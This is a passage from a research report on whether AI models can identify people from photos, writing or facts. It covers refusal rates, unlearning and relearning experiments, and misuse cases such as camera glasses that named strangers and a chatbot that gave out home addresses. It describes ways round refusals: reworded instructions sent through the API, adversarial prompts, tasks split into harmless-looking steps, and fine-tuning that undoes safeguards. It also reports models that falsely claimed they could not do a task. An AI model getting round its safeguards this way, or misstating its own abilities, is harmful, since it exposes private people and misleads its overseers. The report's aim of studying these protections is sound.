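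Instructions worked less evenly on agents that could search the web. Wen and Li told 12 configurations not to identify anyone, then gave them the 143 interviews along with the usual request for a name. The average success rate fell from 75% to 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting fell from over 95% to zero, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half the people, and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more than before.

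An answer without a name could still identify the person. In 58% of such answers, the model described the person in detail, often including their occupation, employer and field. One answer withheld a research fellow's name but gave their subject, two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which a user could type into a search engine. In 37% of the answers without a name, the agent had come across the right name during its search. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under these instructions, but it retrieved the name for 62% of the interviews, so a user who could see its search results could often have read it there.

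## Released models: how often they refuse and what they still know

When a model declines to name someone, the user can't tell whether it recognized the person. A refusal rate measures only how often the model declines, so finding out whether it can still identify people takes a second test in which it has to answer. Developers publish refusal rates much more often than results from this second test.

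### GPT-4V and the meaning of 0%

GPT-4 could already recognize some faces when OpenAI announced it in March 2023, but the company held the feature back. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, one reason was the risk of legal trouble in places that require consent to use biometric data. OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version that accepts pictures, that September, along with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests.

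OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests using photos of celebrities and members of Congress from public datasets, and photos of OpenAI employees to represent semi-private and private people. After safety training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. OpenAI also "steered" the model's accuracy to 0%.

That 0% accuracy is weak evidence about whether GPT-4V could identify people, because it adds almost nothing to the refusal rate. OpenAI offered five possible answers to each question, so a model that recognized nobody but always picked one would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-4V scored below that because it rarely answered. A model that answered only 2% of the questions could not score above 2%, even if it recognized everyone.

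OpenAI separately measured the model's underlying ability to identify people and charted the results in an appendix. In one test, the model had to find the person from a reference picture among others. In the other, it had to name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture.

GPT-4V probably could not have named many of the employees, since most of them likely had few captioned pictures online. For most private people, the refusals probably prevented more wrong names than right ones, which still helps those who would have been misidentified.

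Besides refusing to name people, GPT-4V declined to say whether two pictures showed the same person, to guess age or race, and to make what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences, such as guessing a woman's job when nothing in the picture indicates it. This last rule does little to stop a stalker, because it blocks baseless guesses, which are mostly useless to an attacker, and allows well-founded ones. If the woman at the tram stop wears a hospital lanyard, for example, the rule lets the model say she is probably a nurse.

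The rule was written around faces and names, so it also didn't cover working out where a photograph was taken. In 2023, OpenAI found that the model could usually get no closer than the city, which it considered somewhat reassuring. Two years later, in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 located some photographs far more precisely.

### Plain requests and determined ones

OpenAI (2025) repeated the face test that April for o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering, and for the older o1. All three scored 1, the maximum, on plain requests. Some adversarial requests, which are designed to get past a refusal, worked.

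| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial requests | Chance that at least one of ten adversarial requests works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 93% |
| o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.88 | 72% |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 40% |

The last column, which is not OpenAI's, assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. This is too pessimistic, because a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse similar ones. Even when a model answers, the name may be wrong, and OpenAI gave no accuracy figures for these models. Still, an attacker needs only one answer, so an average over single attempts overstates the protection that refusals provide.

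For other kinds of harm, OpenAI has since used a better measure, which would also suit identification. In one set of tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers adapt as a conversation goes on, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a fixed number of attempts.

The April 2025 scores appear to be the latest that OpenAI has published for naming people in photographs. That July, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced new image tests for hate, extremism, illicit acts, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for four of these categories, and OpenAI ran the same tests on Astra. A good image score for a 2026 model therefore doesn't show whether it names strangers.

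Scores from different years are also hard to compare because OpenAI changed its training goal. Until 2025 it mostly trained models either to help or to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a new method, "safe completions", which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the rules. OpenAI reports that this made the remaining failures less severe, especially on requests that could have good or bad uses.

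When a model is asked to identify someone, a partial answer can be worse than a refusal. Wen and Li found that such an answer may withhold the name but still describe the person in detail. A grader instructed to check only for a name would count that answer as safe.

### Compiling information about a person

A model with web access can help an attacker who already knows the target's name. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) addresses this risk for a tool that reads many web pages and writes a report with citations. OpenAI is concerned that addresses, hobbies, past activities and family ties may each reveal little but a great deal when combined. It trained the model on new examples of privacy requests, added a blocklist and monitored accounts for abuse.

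OpenAI then tested the tool on 255 prompts about personal data, 55 written by hand and 200 generated automatically. It compared the released version with a "rails free" version, which apparently lacked the safeguards. The safeguards removed about nine in ten failures. They raised the score from 0.69 to 0.96 on the handwritten prompts (from about 17 failures to two) and from 0.78 to 0.98 on the generated ones (from about 44 failures to four). But OpenAI created the prompts to test its own policy, so they probably resemble its training examples more than a real stalker's requests would.

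Later products have similar scores. ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. On harder prompts about personal data, modeled on real conversations, it scored 0.93. The voice models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on spoken requests about personal data. OpenAI also had testers try to make these models identify speakers, presumably by their voices, but did not report how often they succeeded.

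Web access greatly increases what a model can find out about people. OpenAI tests this with PersonQA, which asks questions about publicly available facts. Without the web, o3 answered 59% correctly, and OpenAI put its accuracy at 97% with browsing. The share of wrong answers fell from 33% to 2%. OpenAI rightly presents these results as progress against made-up facts, and they benefit a journalist checking a minister's career. They also mean that a refusal now withholds much more reliable information than it did when models often invented biographies.

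### Which people the rules protect

In July 2025, OpenAI's rule was that ChatGPT agent should not go online to fetch or infer "personal data over which people have high expectations of privacy". This covers a home address that the agent works out from several pages as well as one that it finds on a single page. But people don't usually expect their employer or their conference talks to be private, and these are the facts that most often lead from an anonymous account to a name.

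The hard question about faces is whether models should name famous people. In 2023 OpenAI left open whether a model should identify public figures such as the computing pioneer Alan Turing in pictures, and whether blind users should get special treatment. Anthropic's guide for developers, described earlier, makes no exception for famous people. In mid-2025 both companies' usage policies barred users from compromising other people's privacy, which doesn't obviously rule out naming a president photographed giving a speech.

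A test from July 2025 shows how much developers differed in practice. A programmer working on image-labeling software gave six models four images and asked them to name any notable people from left to right. One image showed Barack Obama campaigning in 2008, and another showed Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, with his wife, Priscilla Chan. The other two were a new film poster with four actors and the programmer's own profile picture.

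| Model | Obama | Zuckerberg and Chan | Film poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | No name | No names | No names |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | No name | No names | No names |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Correct | Right names, wrong order | Cast of an older film |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) | Correct | One right, one wrong | Wrong actors |
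| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Correct | Correct | Characters' names only |

The programmer then changed the instructions, and both of the models that had refused named Obama, Zuckerberg and Chan. They also named all four actors, though Claude put two of them in the wrong order. The change required no retraining and only ordinary developer access. Both models had therefore recognized Obama, Zuckerberg and Chan even when they refused to name them. The poster is weaker evidence, because a model could read the film's title and recall the cast from news reports.

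No model named the programmer, before or after the change. After the change, GPT-4.1 answered that it did not know, and Claude only described the picture. This fits the experiments on training data, in which recognition depended on the number of captioned pictures. It also means that these two models' refusals mostly withheld the names of famous people, who are least at risk from a stranger identifying them. Moderately well-known people, such as a local politician or someone who was once in the news, would have been a more useful test.

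The reason given in a refusal can also be false. Mistral's model named Obama, but shortly afterward it responded to the programmer's picture with a statement that it could not identify people in images.

Four pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, and all six models are now old. But even one case of a model naming someone after a change of instructions shows that its earlier refusal was not due to a lack of knowledge.

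### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

The opposite result, where a model names people but its successor doesn't, is harder to interpret. The successor may have lost the ability to identify people, or may have become less willing to use it.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized Kelsey Piper's unpublished writing in April 2026, but not consistently. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) notes that repeated tests produced near-misses, in which the model's guesses stayed within a small group of connected writers.

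Anthropic released Opus 4.8 at the end of May, and several people who had tried the same test on Opus 4.7 repeated it. They reported that Opus 4.8 refused more often and that its guesses were wrong more often. One writer with a small online following, whom Opus 4.7 had often recognized, got no correct answer from Opus 4.8. A better-known writer had to argue with it through four messages before it offered any names, and the right one was not among the first twenty. Opus 4.7 had answered the same request correctly and without objection.

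There are at least four possible explanations.

Anthropic may have trained the model not to name authors, since a government official could otherwise paste in a dissident's pamphlet and ask who wrote it. But if the model could still identify authors and had only been trained to refuse, it should give the right name once a user persuades it to answer, as the two models in the picture test did. When persuaded to name the better-known writer, it gave twenty wrong names. The reported refusals also don't sound like a privacy rule. Users say Opus 4.8 insisted that it was incapable of the task, and sometimes suggested that people who said earlier versions could do it were fooling themselves or trying to manipulate it.

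Training for honesty is a more likely explanation for those replies. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was markedly more honest than earlier models when working as an agent, for example in admitting that code was flawed. A model trained not to claim more than it can support might well stop guessing who wrote a text, because most such guesses are wrong. It could also learn to deny an ability that it has. Opus 4.8 seems to have been similarly overcautious on a standard test of social bias. Anthropic reports that it correctly answered 72% of the questions whose answers were stated in the text, down from 81% for Opus 4.7, because it more often replied that the answer could not be determined.

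Honesty training doesn't easily explain why the guesses got worse, since a model that guesses only when it is fairly sure should be right more often. The way users got the guesses may be part of the reason. If Opus 4.8 guesses only when users press it, many of its guesses will be about texts it is unsure of, and a long argument beforehand may contain misleading hints.

A general decline in ability is unlikely, because Anthropic found Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of its capability tests. But a narrower decline is possible. Models learn to recognize authors as a by-product of training on a great deal of text by named people, and a developer could weaken that ability by accident, for instance by training on more AI-written text. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened with Opus 4.8.

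That leaves chance, which probably explains some of the reports but not all. Users had widely varying success with Opus 4.7, and people who notice a change are more likely to write about it. But if a model recognizes someone half the time, it will fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so a real change would show up quickly in repeated tests. Chance also can't easily explain the new style of refusal. However, Opus 4.8 had not lost the ability altogether. In at least one test, before the conversation with the twenty wrong names, it identified the same writer from 500 words of an unpublished post with the most obvious clues removed.

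The most likely main cause seems to be honesty training, or some other change that made the model less willing to guess. This is a judgment about the model's behavior, not Anthropic's aims. The company's statement that it had substantially reduced unnecessary refusals doesn't settle the matter either, because a developer who wanted a model to protect anonymous writers would not consider those refusals unnecessary.

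Two experiments could separate the explanations. The first would give Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 the same texts with a list of five possible authors and require a choice. If Opus 4.8 chose correctly as often as Opus 4.7, the knowledge would still be there. Only Anthropic could run the second, because during training it keeps a "helpful only" version of each model without safeguards. If that version of Opus 4.8 named authors as well as Opus 4.7 did, the later training would be responsible for the difference.

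Whatever changed in Opus 4.8 did not stop researchers who used later models. When Desai and colleagues tested later Claude models that autumn, refusals were rare through the API. Fable 5.2 often refused, however, when the request was short and came through Anthropic's tool for programmers. The users who compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 may have seen the same sensitivity to wording, in which case part of the apparent change would disappear with a different prompt.

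Anthropic's testers found Opus 4.8 more willing than Opus 4.7 to question the reasons users gave for tracking someone. But it did worse than other recent models in a test of malicious computer use, mainly because it more readily treated requests to collect public data as ordinary technical work. It might therefore have been more likely to help an attacker list everyone at a company, though it was less likely to help one identify the author of a pamphlet.

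### Dividing the work into harmless steps

These figures all concern requests that a model could recognize as attempts to identify someone or invade their privacy. An attacker can instead split the work into requests that each look harmless. For example, a manager who wants to identify the nurse behind an anonymous blog can ask a model to list the writer's interests and career history, then ask in a separate conversation which hospitals run a certain training program.

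This is a serious objection to relying on refusals, and stricter refusals would not resolve it. A model that declined to summarize a stranger's posts would fail huge numbers of innocent users, and the manager could still get the summary in other ways. Ko and colleagues found no refusals when identification could happen during an ordinary analysis.

A developer can look for misuse across several requests as well as within each one. OpenAI reports that for GPT-5.6 it runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations which "would not be clear from any single moment". With Astra, OpenAI tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and found improvements in conversations about self-harm and violence. OpenAI can also make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as high risk, which gives it an option between ignoring an account and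 closing it.

Identification is harder to monitor this way because harmful requests look so similar to innocent ones. Someone searching for a lost school friend may send the same request as someone searching for a former partner who has fled. If misuse is rare, most flagged accounts may also be innocent. Suppose one account in 10,000 is trying to find someone in order to harm them, and a monitor flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of all others. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be dangerous. The company could not fairly suspend them all, and reviewing them would mean having staff read thousands of private conversations.

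Monitoring is much more promising against someone who wants to identify people in bulk. Requests to profile 10,000 strangers make an obvious pattern, and few ordinary users do anything like it. Account limits would also slow bulk identification, though a stalker with one target would never reach them. If each account could run 50 web searches for people a day (a hypothetical figure), searching for 10,000 people would take 200 days, or ten days with 20 accounts. Opening the extra accounts costs money and creates another pattern to detect.

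Neither measure works against an attacker who splits the steps among different companies' models or runs some steps on an open-weight model at home, because each company sees only part of the process. The manager could do the first step on a laptop and use a monitored service only for the web search.

Another reply is that refusals may still stop less determined attackers, even though determined ones get through. The three OpenAI models tested in April 2025 refused essentially every plain request to identify a face. Someone who photographed a stranger on impulse and asked one of them who she was would have got no answer, and might have given up. Breaking the task into steps takes planning, some idea of how identification works, and enough patience to discard wrong leads. The changed instructions in the picture test were simple, but the programmer knew how to send them through the API, which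 most chat app users have never used. This seems the best reason to keep refusals that experts can defeat, though no developer has published how many people give up after being refused.

Attackers may also be unable to trust the names they get. An official who gets a name from a model that first refused can't easily check it, whereas someone who tricks a model into explaining how to build a device can test the device. The long argument that overcame the refusal might also have biased the model toward naming a certain kind of person. A list of twenty names is of little help to an official who doesn't know whether the right one is among them.

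This protection is weaker than it sounds because attackers can check a name by repeating the question or by comparing it with what they already know about the target. A government that punishes critics may not need to be sure which of the twenty people on the list is the writer. If it is willing to question them all, an unreliable answer doesn't protect the writer and puts the other nineteen in danger.

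## Experiments on removing the ability and on recovering it

Refusal training leaves most of a model's ability to identify people intact, which is why a change of instructions could get names from models that had declined to give them. To target the ability itself, a developer can filter faces or names out of the training data, make a finished model unlearn particular people, or alter the internal signals the model uses when it handles personal information. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on small open-weight models and invented people.

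### Blurring faces before training

Blurring the faces in a model's training pictures does little harm to its other abilities. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) blurred the faces in a standard collection of photographs for training object recognition, and accuracy fell by at most 1.0%. The models adapted to other tasks, including judging attributes of faces, as well as models trained on the original pictures did. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) found 142 neurons (individual units inside a model) that responded selectively to human faces in models trained on the blurred pictures. A model can therefore learn a good deal about faces from blurred pictures, and someone could build on that later.

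ImageNet's labels name objects, so neither study shows what blurring does to a model's knowledge of who people are. The larger risk comes from collections with captions. One of the largest public ones, CommonPool, has 12.8 billion captioned pictures from the web, and its download software blurs every face it detects unless the user turns this off. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the collection, conjectured that some people would still be identifiable, because the detector could miss faces and some celebrities and athletes wear distinctive clothes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that the software had missed at least 100 million pictures of real faces.

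That is a small share of the collection, but it matters because models can learn to recognize a person from few pictures. The detector caught about 91% of faces in its makers' own test. At that rate, someone with 100 captioned pictures would have about nine left unblurred. In the CLIP experiment described earlier, ten pictures of each actor were enough for the models to recognize about two thirds of them. Someone with ten captioned pictures would have about one left unblurred, and one picture each was enough for the models to recognize a quarter of the actors. The real risk is probably lower, since detectors tend to miss small or turned faces, which teach a model less. Blurring therefore protects people with a handful of pictures online more than it protects well-known people.

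The protection also depends on how faces are obscured. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) approximately reversed the blurring that two common software libraries produce. They assumed that the attacker knows the exact software and settings, which is realistic when a dataset comes with its own blurring code. Covering faces with a black box was the safest method, and coarse pixelation was safer than blurring. Both reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks, though black boxes made it harder for models to learn body poses.

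### Making a finished model forget someone

Blurring can't help a person whose face and name a model has already learned. Retraining the model without that person's data would work, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead. Researchers usually test these methods with invented people, so that they know exactly what the model has learned about them. They fine-tune a model on these people (train it further on a smaller set of examples), then try to make it forget some of them.

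The training objective starts from a measure of how badly the model predicts the right answers, called the loss. For a set S of questions about pictures, with right answers, the loss is

L(S) = the average over S of (1/n) Σⱼ −log p(wⱼ | picture, question, earlier words)

Here n is the number of words in the right answer, wⱼ is its j-th word, and p is the probability the model gives that word. (Models actually work with word fragments.) If the model gives every word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives every word 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Ordinary training lowers the loss. A method called gradient difference splits the questions into a set F about the people to forget and a set R about the people to keep, and lowers

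L_diff = −L(F) + L(R)

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on F, so correct answers about the people to be forgotten become less likely. The second term keeps correct answers about everyone else likely. A simpler method, gradient ascent, uses only the first term. Because L(F) can grow without limit, training can keep lowering the objective long after those people's details are gone. This damages the rest of the model, so researchers stop training early.

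Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, compared several unlearning methods on a test called FIUBench. They paired 400 computer-generated faces with invented names, addresses, health records and criminal histories, trained a model on all of them, and then tried to make it forget 20 of the people. The table gives results for a model with about 3 billion parameters. The first row shows a model that was never trained on those 20, which is what perfect unlearning would produce.

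| Method | Forgotten details given | With reworded questions | Answer quality, other people | General picture tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the 20 | 13% | 15% | 83 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 14% | 15% | 10 | 61 |
| Gradient difference | 19% | 19% | 37 | 80 |
| KL minimization | 41% | 47% | 57 | 93 |
| Training to refuse | 7% | 7% | 34 | 91 |

Gradient ascent removed almost all of the model's information about the 20 people, but it also ruined the model's answers about the other 380. On a larger model with 11 billion parameters, it lowered the score on the general picture tests to zero. KL minimization, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions about the people to be kept, did less damage but removed much less of the information about the 20.

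Rewording the questions recovered little, except after KL minimization. Ma and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by measuring how confident each model was in the words of its answers. The model that had learned to refuse scored 64 and the model that never knew the people scored 12, so they conclude that the private details were still in the refusing model. They are probably right, but the scores are weak evidence. By their description, they ran the test on answers the model generated itself, and a model trained on stock refusals is likely to be very confident in the words of a refusal.

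### Damage to everyone else

In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) used 500 invented people, plus 153 real celebrities whom they did not try to make the model forget. They also tested the model on the people it was meant to forget, using reworded questions and new pictures of the same faces from other angles.

Gradient ascent was barely selective. When the researchers used it to remove knowledge of 25 people from the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5, the share of blanks about them that the model filled in correctly fell from 26% to 17%. The share also fell from 28% to 19% for the people the model was supposed to remember, and from 17% to 9% for celebrities. Standing instructions not to reveal private information did almost no damage, but they lowered the share for the 25 people only to 24%.

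Tests with new pictures and wordings showed that some of the forgetting was incomplete. In a second model, Idefics2, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions by about 18 percentage points, but by only 9 on the altered ones. Unlearning from text alone worked better when the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, while unlearning from pictures and text together worked better on multiple-choice questions about pictures. A developer who removes someone's details from a model's text answers can't assume that the model will no longer give those details when shown the person's photograph.

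These tests mostly measure whether a model can give facts about a person the user has already specified, whereas identification means going from a clue to a person. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used 60 invented people, each with 24 images, and tested both directions after trying to make models forget five of those people. They compared seven methods for doing this on six open-weight models.

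One of the more selective results came from a version of MMUnlearner, a method that changes only the parameters that seem most involved in the knowledge to be removed. On a model with 4 billion parameters, it lowered correct answers about the five people from 99% to 45% and kept 94% for the others. The researchers then tested facts that the model had originally answered correctly in both directions. After unlearning, the model gave the fact when asked about the person 40% of the time, but it still named the person when given the fact 100% of the time. On a model twice as large, the figures were 4% and 60%. Some other models showed the opposite imbalance. A company that checked only whether its model still revealed someone's address could therefore miss that the model still named the person when given the address.

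The 4-billion-parameter model could also still answer indirect questions about the people it was meant to forget. When a question combined details about relatives, other facts and pictures, the model was right 76% of the time, slightly more often than before unlearning. A model that had never learned about these people scored 24%.

Another version of MMUnlearner came close to making the larger model forget the five people. The model scored only 2 to 11 points higher on them than a model never trained on them, but its accuracy on the other 55 people fell from 100% to 63%. Removing five people also usually left more information in the model than removing one did, which is discouraging for a company that might get thousands of removal requests.

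The model learned about all of these people from a short round of training on tidy profiles. A real person's name may appear with their face in many captions, articles and forum posts, which probably makes the link between the two harder to remove.

### Steering a model away from personal information

A developer can also change how a model reacts to personal information in general, rather than remove its knowledge of particular people. In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with and without private details, recorded the internal activity each sentence produced, and used the differences to calculate a direction, v, that corresponds to sensitive information. They then changed the weights W in some of the model's later layers to W + cv, where c sets the strength of the change. If c is too small, the model still complies with requests for private details,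 and if it is too large, the model starts refusing harmless requests.

With a suitable c, the altered models refused 93.3% of requests for personal information on average, up from under 2%. They refused at most 1.3% of unrelated questions about pictures and 6.5% of harmless questions about real scanned documents. A warning in the system prompt was much less predictable, and made two of the three models refuse everything, including the unrelated questions.

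The 93.3% figure doesn't measure whether a model can recognize a face. The tests asked models to read addresses, email addresses and phone numbers printed in tables or beside a portrait. Zhang and colleagues also counted nonsense output as refusal, so some of the successes may be broken answers. They varied the wording of the questions and added scanning marks to the images, and refusal rates stayed at 85% or more. Refusals were most reliable for addresses, at 97% or more, and less so for phone numbers and email addresses. (For one model, the paper gives both 79% and 35% as the refusal rate for email addresses.)

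Some of the failures closely resemble attribute inference. The altered models occasionally ignored the printed address and guessed where someone lived from their name and appearance. This fits the method, which makes refusal more likely but leaves the model able to read and reason. Zhang and colleagues did not try to undo the change by further training, but there is little reason to expect it to withstand such training better than other trained refusals do.

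### What further training brings back

By 2023, researchers had found that a little further training could remove a model's refusals, even unintentionally and with harmless data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review this work and conclude that people could consistently undo the existing safeguards on open-weight models within several hundred training steps (parameter updates). A common explanation is that safety training changes a model's behavior only superficially and leaves its abilities largely intact.

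Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026; not the team that built InferLink) tested this on MLLMU-Bench with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL. They had the model unlearn 25 people, retrained it on some of them, and asked it about the rest. Before unlearning, the model had answered 84% of questions about the 25 correctly. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points its accuracy rose after retraining on questions about the people it was not retrained on.

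| Unlearning method | Correct after unlearning | Retrained on 10% | Retrained on 20% | Retrained on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40% | +8.0 | +20.8 | +30.4 |
| Negative preference optimization | 60% | +4.3 | +10.0 | +11.8 |
| Gradient difference | 54% | +2.9 | +3.3 | +7.8 |
| KL minimization | 72% | −1.0 | +5.0 | +7.8 |
| PAVA (the team's method) | 36% | +2.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the last three columns. Some answers may have been lucky guesses, but a gain of 30 points means that gradient ascent had mostly hidden the facts rather than erased them. An attacker who knows a few of the people a company has removed from its model might therefore recover facts about others.

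PAVA held up much better. To find where the model seemed to store identities, the team swapped a person's picture for someone else's and checked which parts of the model could restore the original answer. These were in its early and middle layers. PAVA changes only those parts, and it also trains the model to keep answering questions about hair, clothes and background in the forgotten people's pictures. But the model still answered 36% of the questions about the forgotten people correctly, and its accuracy on the others fell from 83% to 75%. The test included only 25 people, so one or two answers could account for differences of a few points.

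*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports strong resistance to relearning. Retraining on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%, although retraining on larger shares restored more accuracy.

Making a model resist the recovery of removed knowledge can reduce its general ability. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared methods for removing knowledge from a small Google model. With the most resistant method, only 9% of recovery attempts succeeded, but the model's average score on two general picture tests dropped to 35%. The paper's own method best balanced resistance and general ability, with a combined score of 55 out of 100. The improvement was modest, since the most resistant method would score about 51 by the same formula.

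These results are encouraging, but the attacks were fairly mild. An attacker with an open-weight model can train it for much longer and try several approaches.

### Knowledge that was never there

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much harsher test on models that had never learned the unwanted material, in this case biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents that contained suspicious terms. In one version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering took under 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, though their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents.

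The filtered models were then trained on the missing biology for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text. The filtering still limited what they knew, and its effect lasted over ten times longer than that of the best safeguards added after training. Unrelated training on encyclopedia articles quickly weakened those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge of biology.

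Filtering left one large gap, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a passage, such as a web search result. One of the added safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this. But no defense in the study withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

This applies only partly to identities. A model can relearn a face and its name much faster than a field of biology. In the CLIP experiment, 75 captioned pictures of each actor were enough for models to learn over 95% of the actors. Anyone with the pictures and names could probably teach a filtered model to identify those people in far fewer than 10,000 steps.

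However, an attacker who wants to learn a stranger's name can't include it in the training data. If the model never saw the stranger's name alongside their face, training it on other people's pictures won't reveal the name, because the model has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. The attacker could train on a huge collection of named pictures and hope that the stranger is in it, but face search software could use that collection directly. Filtering names out of captions therefore gives people quite durable protection against recognition from a model's memory, even though a model can easily relearn any one person.

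Biology is also easier to filter in one respect, because suspicious documents share a vocabulary, whereas names appear in every kind of document. A model trained without any names would know little about history or politics. A better target is the link between a face and a name, which a developer could break by removing names only from the captions of pictures that show people. The model could then still read and write about a senator without recognizing the senator's face. Nobody in these studies has trained a model this way and then tried to restore the ability with thousands of steps of further training, so we can only infer from the biology result that the safeguard would last.

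### Face matching is easier to restore

Face matching generalizes to people outside the training data, so an attacker doesn't need any pictures of the target to train a model to do it. Large public collections of labeled faces, such as CelebA, the source of MLLMU-Bench's celebrities, are enough.

Further training on faces made FaceLLM-8B better at matching them than the general models in the same test. Those models had not had their face matching removed first, so the comparison doesn't show that training can restore a removed ability. But models trained on blurred pictures still develop units that respond to faces, which suggests that an attempt to remove the skill would leave a good starting point for retraining. Few attackers would need to restore it, though, because dedicated software matches faces better.

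None of these methods does much to prevent identification from scattered facts, because an agent can still find the name on a web page. Similarly, the filtered biology models could still answer a question when the text they were given contained the answer.

### Open-weight models and training on a company's servers

People often don't need to recover the ability in open-weight models because developers withheld little of it. The open-weight models in the July 2025 picture test named Obama when simply asked, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused almost no requests in MultiPriv. Some developers say they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

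A maker that wants to withhold identification would have to do it before release, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Filtering the training data seems the best choice, because refusals and weak unlearning may not survive even a customer's harmless retraining. Filtering would not affect older models, which anyone can keep using. But what those models remember goes out of date, and they can't recognize from memory anyone whose pictures first appeared online after they were trained.

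A company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets customers fine-tune it through an API has much more control over what they do. It can inspect the pictures and captions they upload, keep its usual filters on the customized model, and close an account. Inspecting the uploads is not enough, because harmless data can also weaken refusals. The company would need to repeat its identification tests on each customized model before the customer could use it.

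The difficult cases would be customers with a good reason to train on named faces. A theater might want a model that sorts its rehearsal photographs by actor, and its upload would look much like that of a man who has collected pictures of his neighbors. The company could ask for evidence of consent and limit the number of people in each upload. It could also test whether the finished model had become better at matching strangers' faces, an ability the theater doesn't need.

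## Case reports: misuse, and the tools that remain when one supplier abstains

A developer controls only its own model, and an attacker who gets a refusal can try something else. Case reports help show what a refusal achieves in practice. The useful questions about each are which step the AI did, whether a safeguard impeded it, and whether another tool would have worked as well.

### Glasses that named strangers

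In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built glasses that could name people on the street. They used a pair of camera glasses that Meta sells to anyone, and according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* they tried the system on people who had no idea what was happening. The Harvard Crimson (2024) describes how the system, called I-XRAY, worked:

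1. The glasses sent video to a phone through an Instagram livestream.
2. A program picked out the faces and submitted them to face search engines, chiefly PimEyes, which anyone can use for a fee.
3. If the matching pictures came with a name, the software looked the name up in public databases for phone numbers and home addresses.

Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* adds that a language model helped work out the person's name and occupation, and that the system could also find relatives and partial Social Security numbers.

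The language model probably contributed little. PimEyes matched the face, and the databases supplied the address. The model worked on text from web pages after the face had been matched, so a rule against naming faces would not have applied. The glasses had no safeguard against this use either, since livestreaming is one of their ordinary functions, and Engadget points out that many other cameras would have worked. The students did not release their code, but they wrote it in only four days, so withholding it wouldn't delay another competent programmer for long.

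One of the people they identified was Kashif Hoda, who was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man claimed to recognize him and mentioned his work. The doors closed before Hoda could ask how the man knew him. WBUR (2025) reports that he found out a month later, when the students' video went viral.

A phone photo and a PimEyes subscription would have produced the same name a few minutes later. The glasses let the wearer use the name while Hoda was still standing there. That matters little to a stalker who plans to turn up the next day, but a good deal to a con artist who wants to pass for an old colleague.

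### Home addresses from a name

In the next case, the attacker would already have a name and want an address. In December 2025, Dupré described in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* giving Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some prompts were just a name and the word "address". Ten answers included the person's current home address, seven an old one, and four a current work address. Twelve gave addresses for other people, often with similar names, and Grok declined only once. These counts add up to 34, so at least one answer must belong in two groups. Grok often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses.

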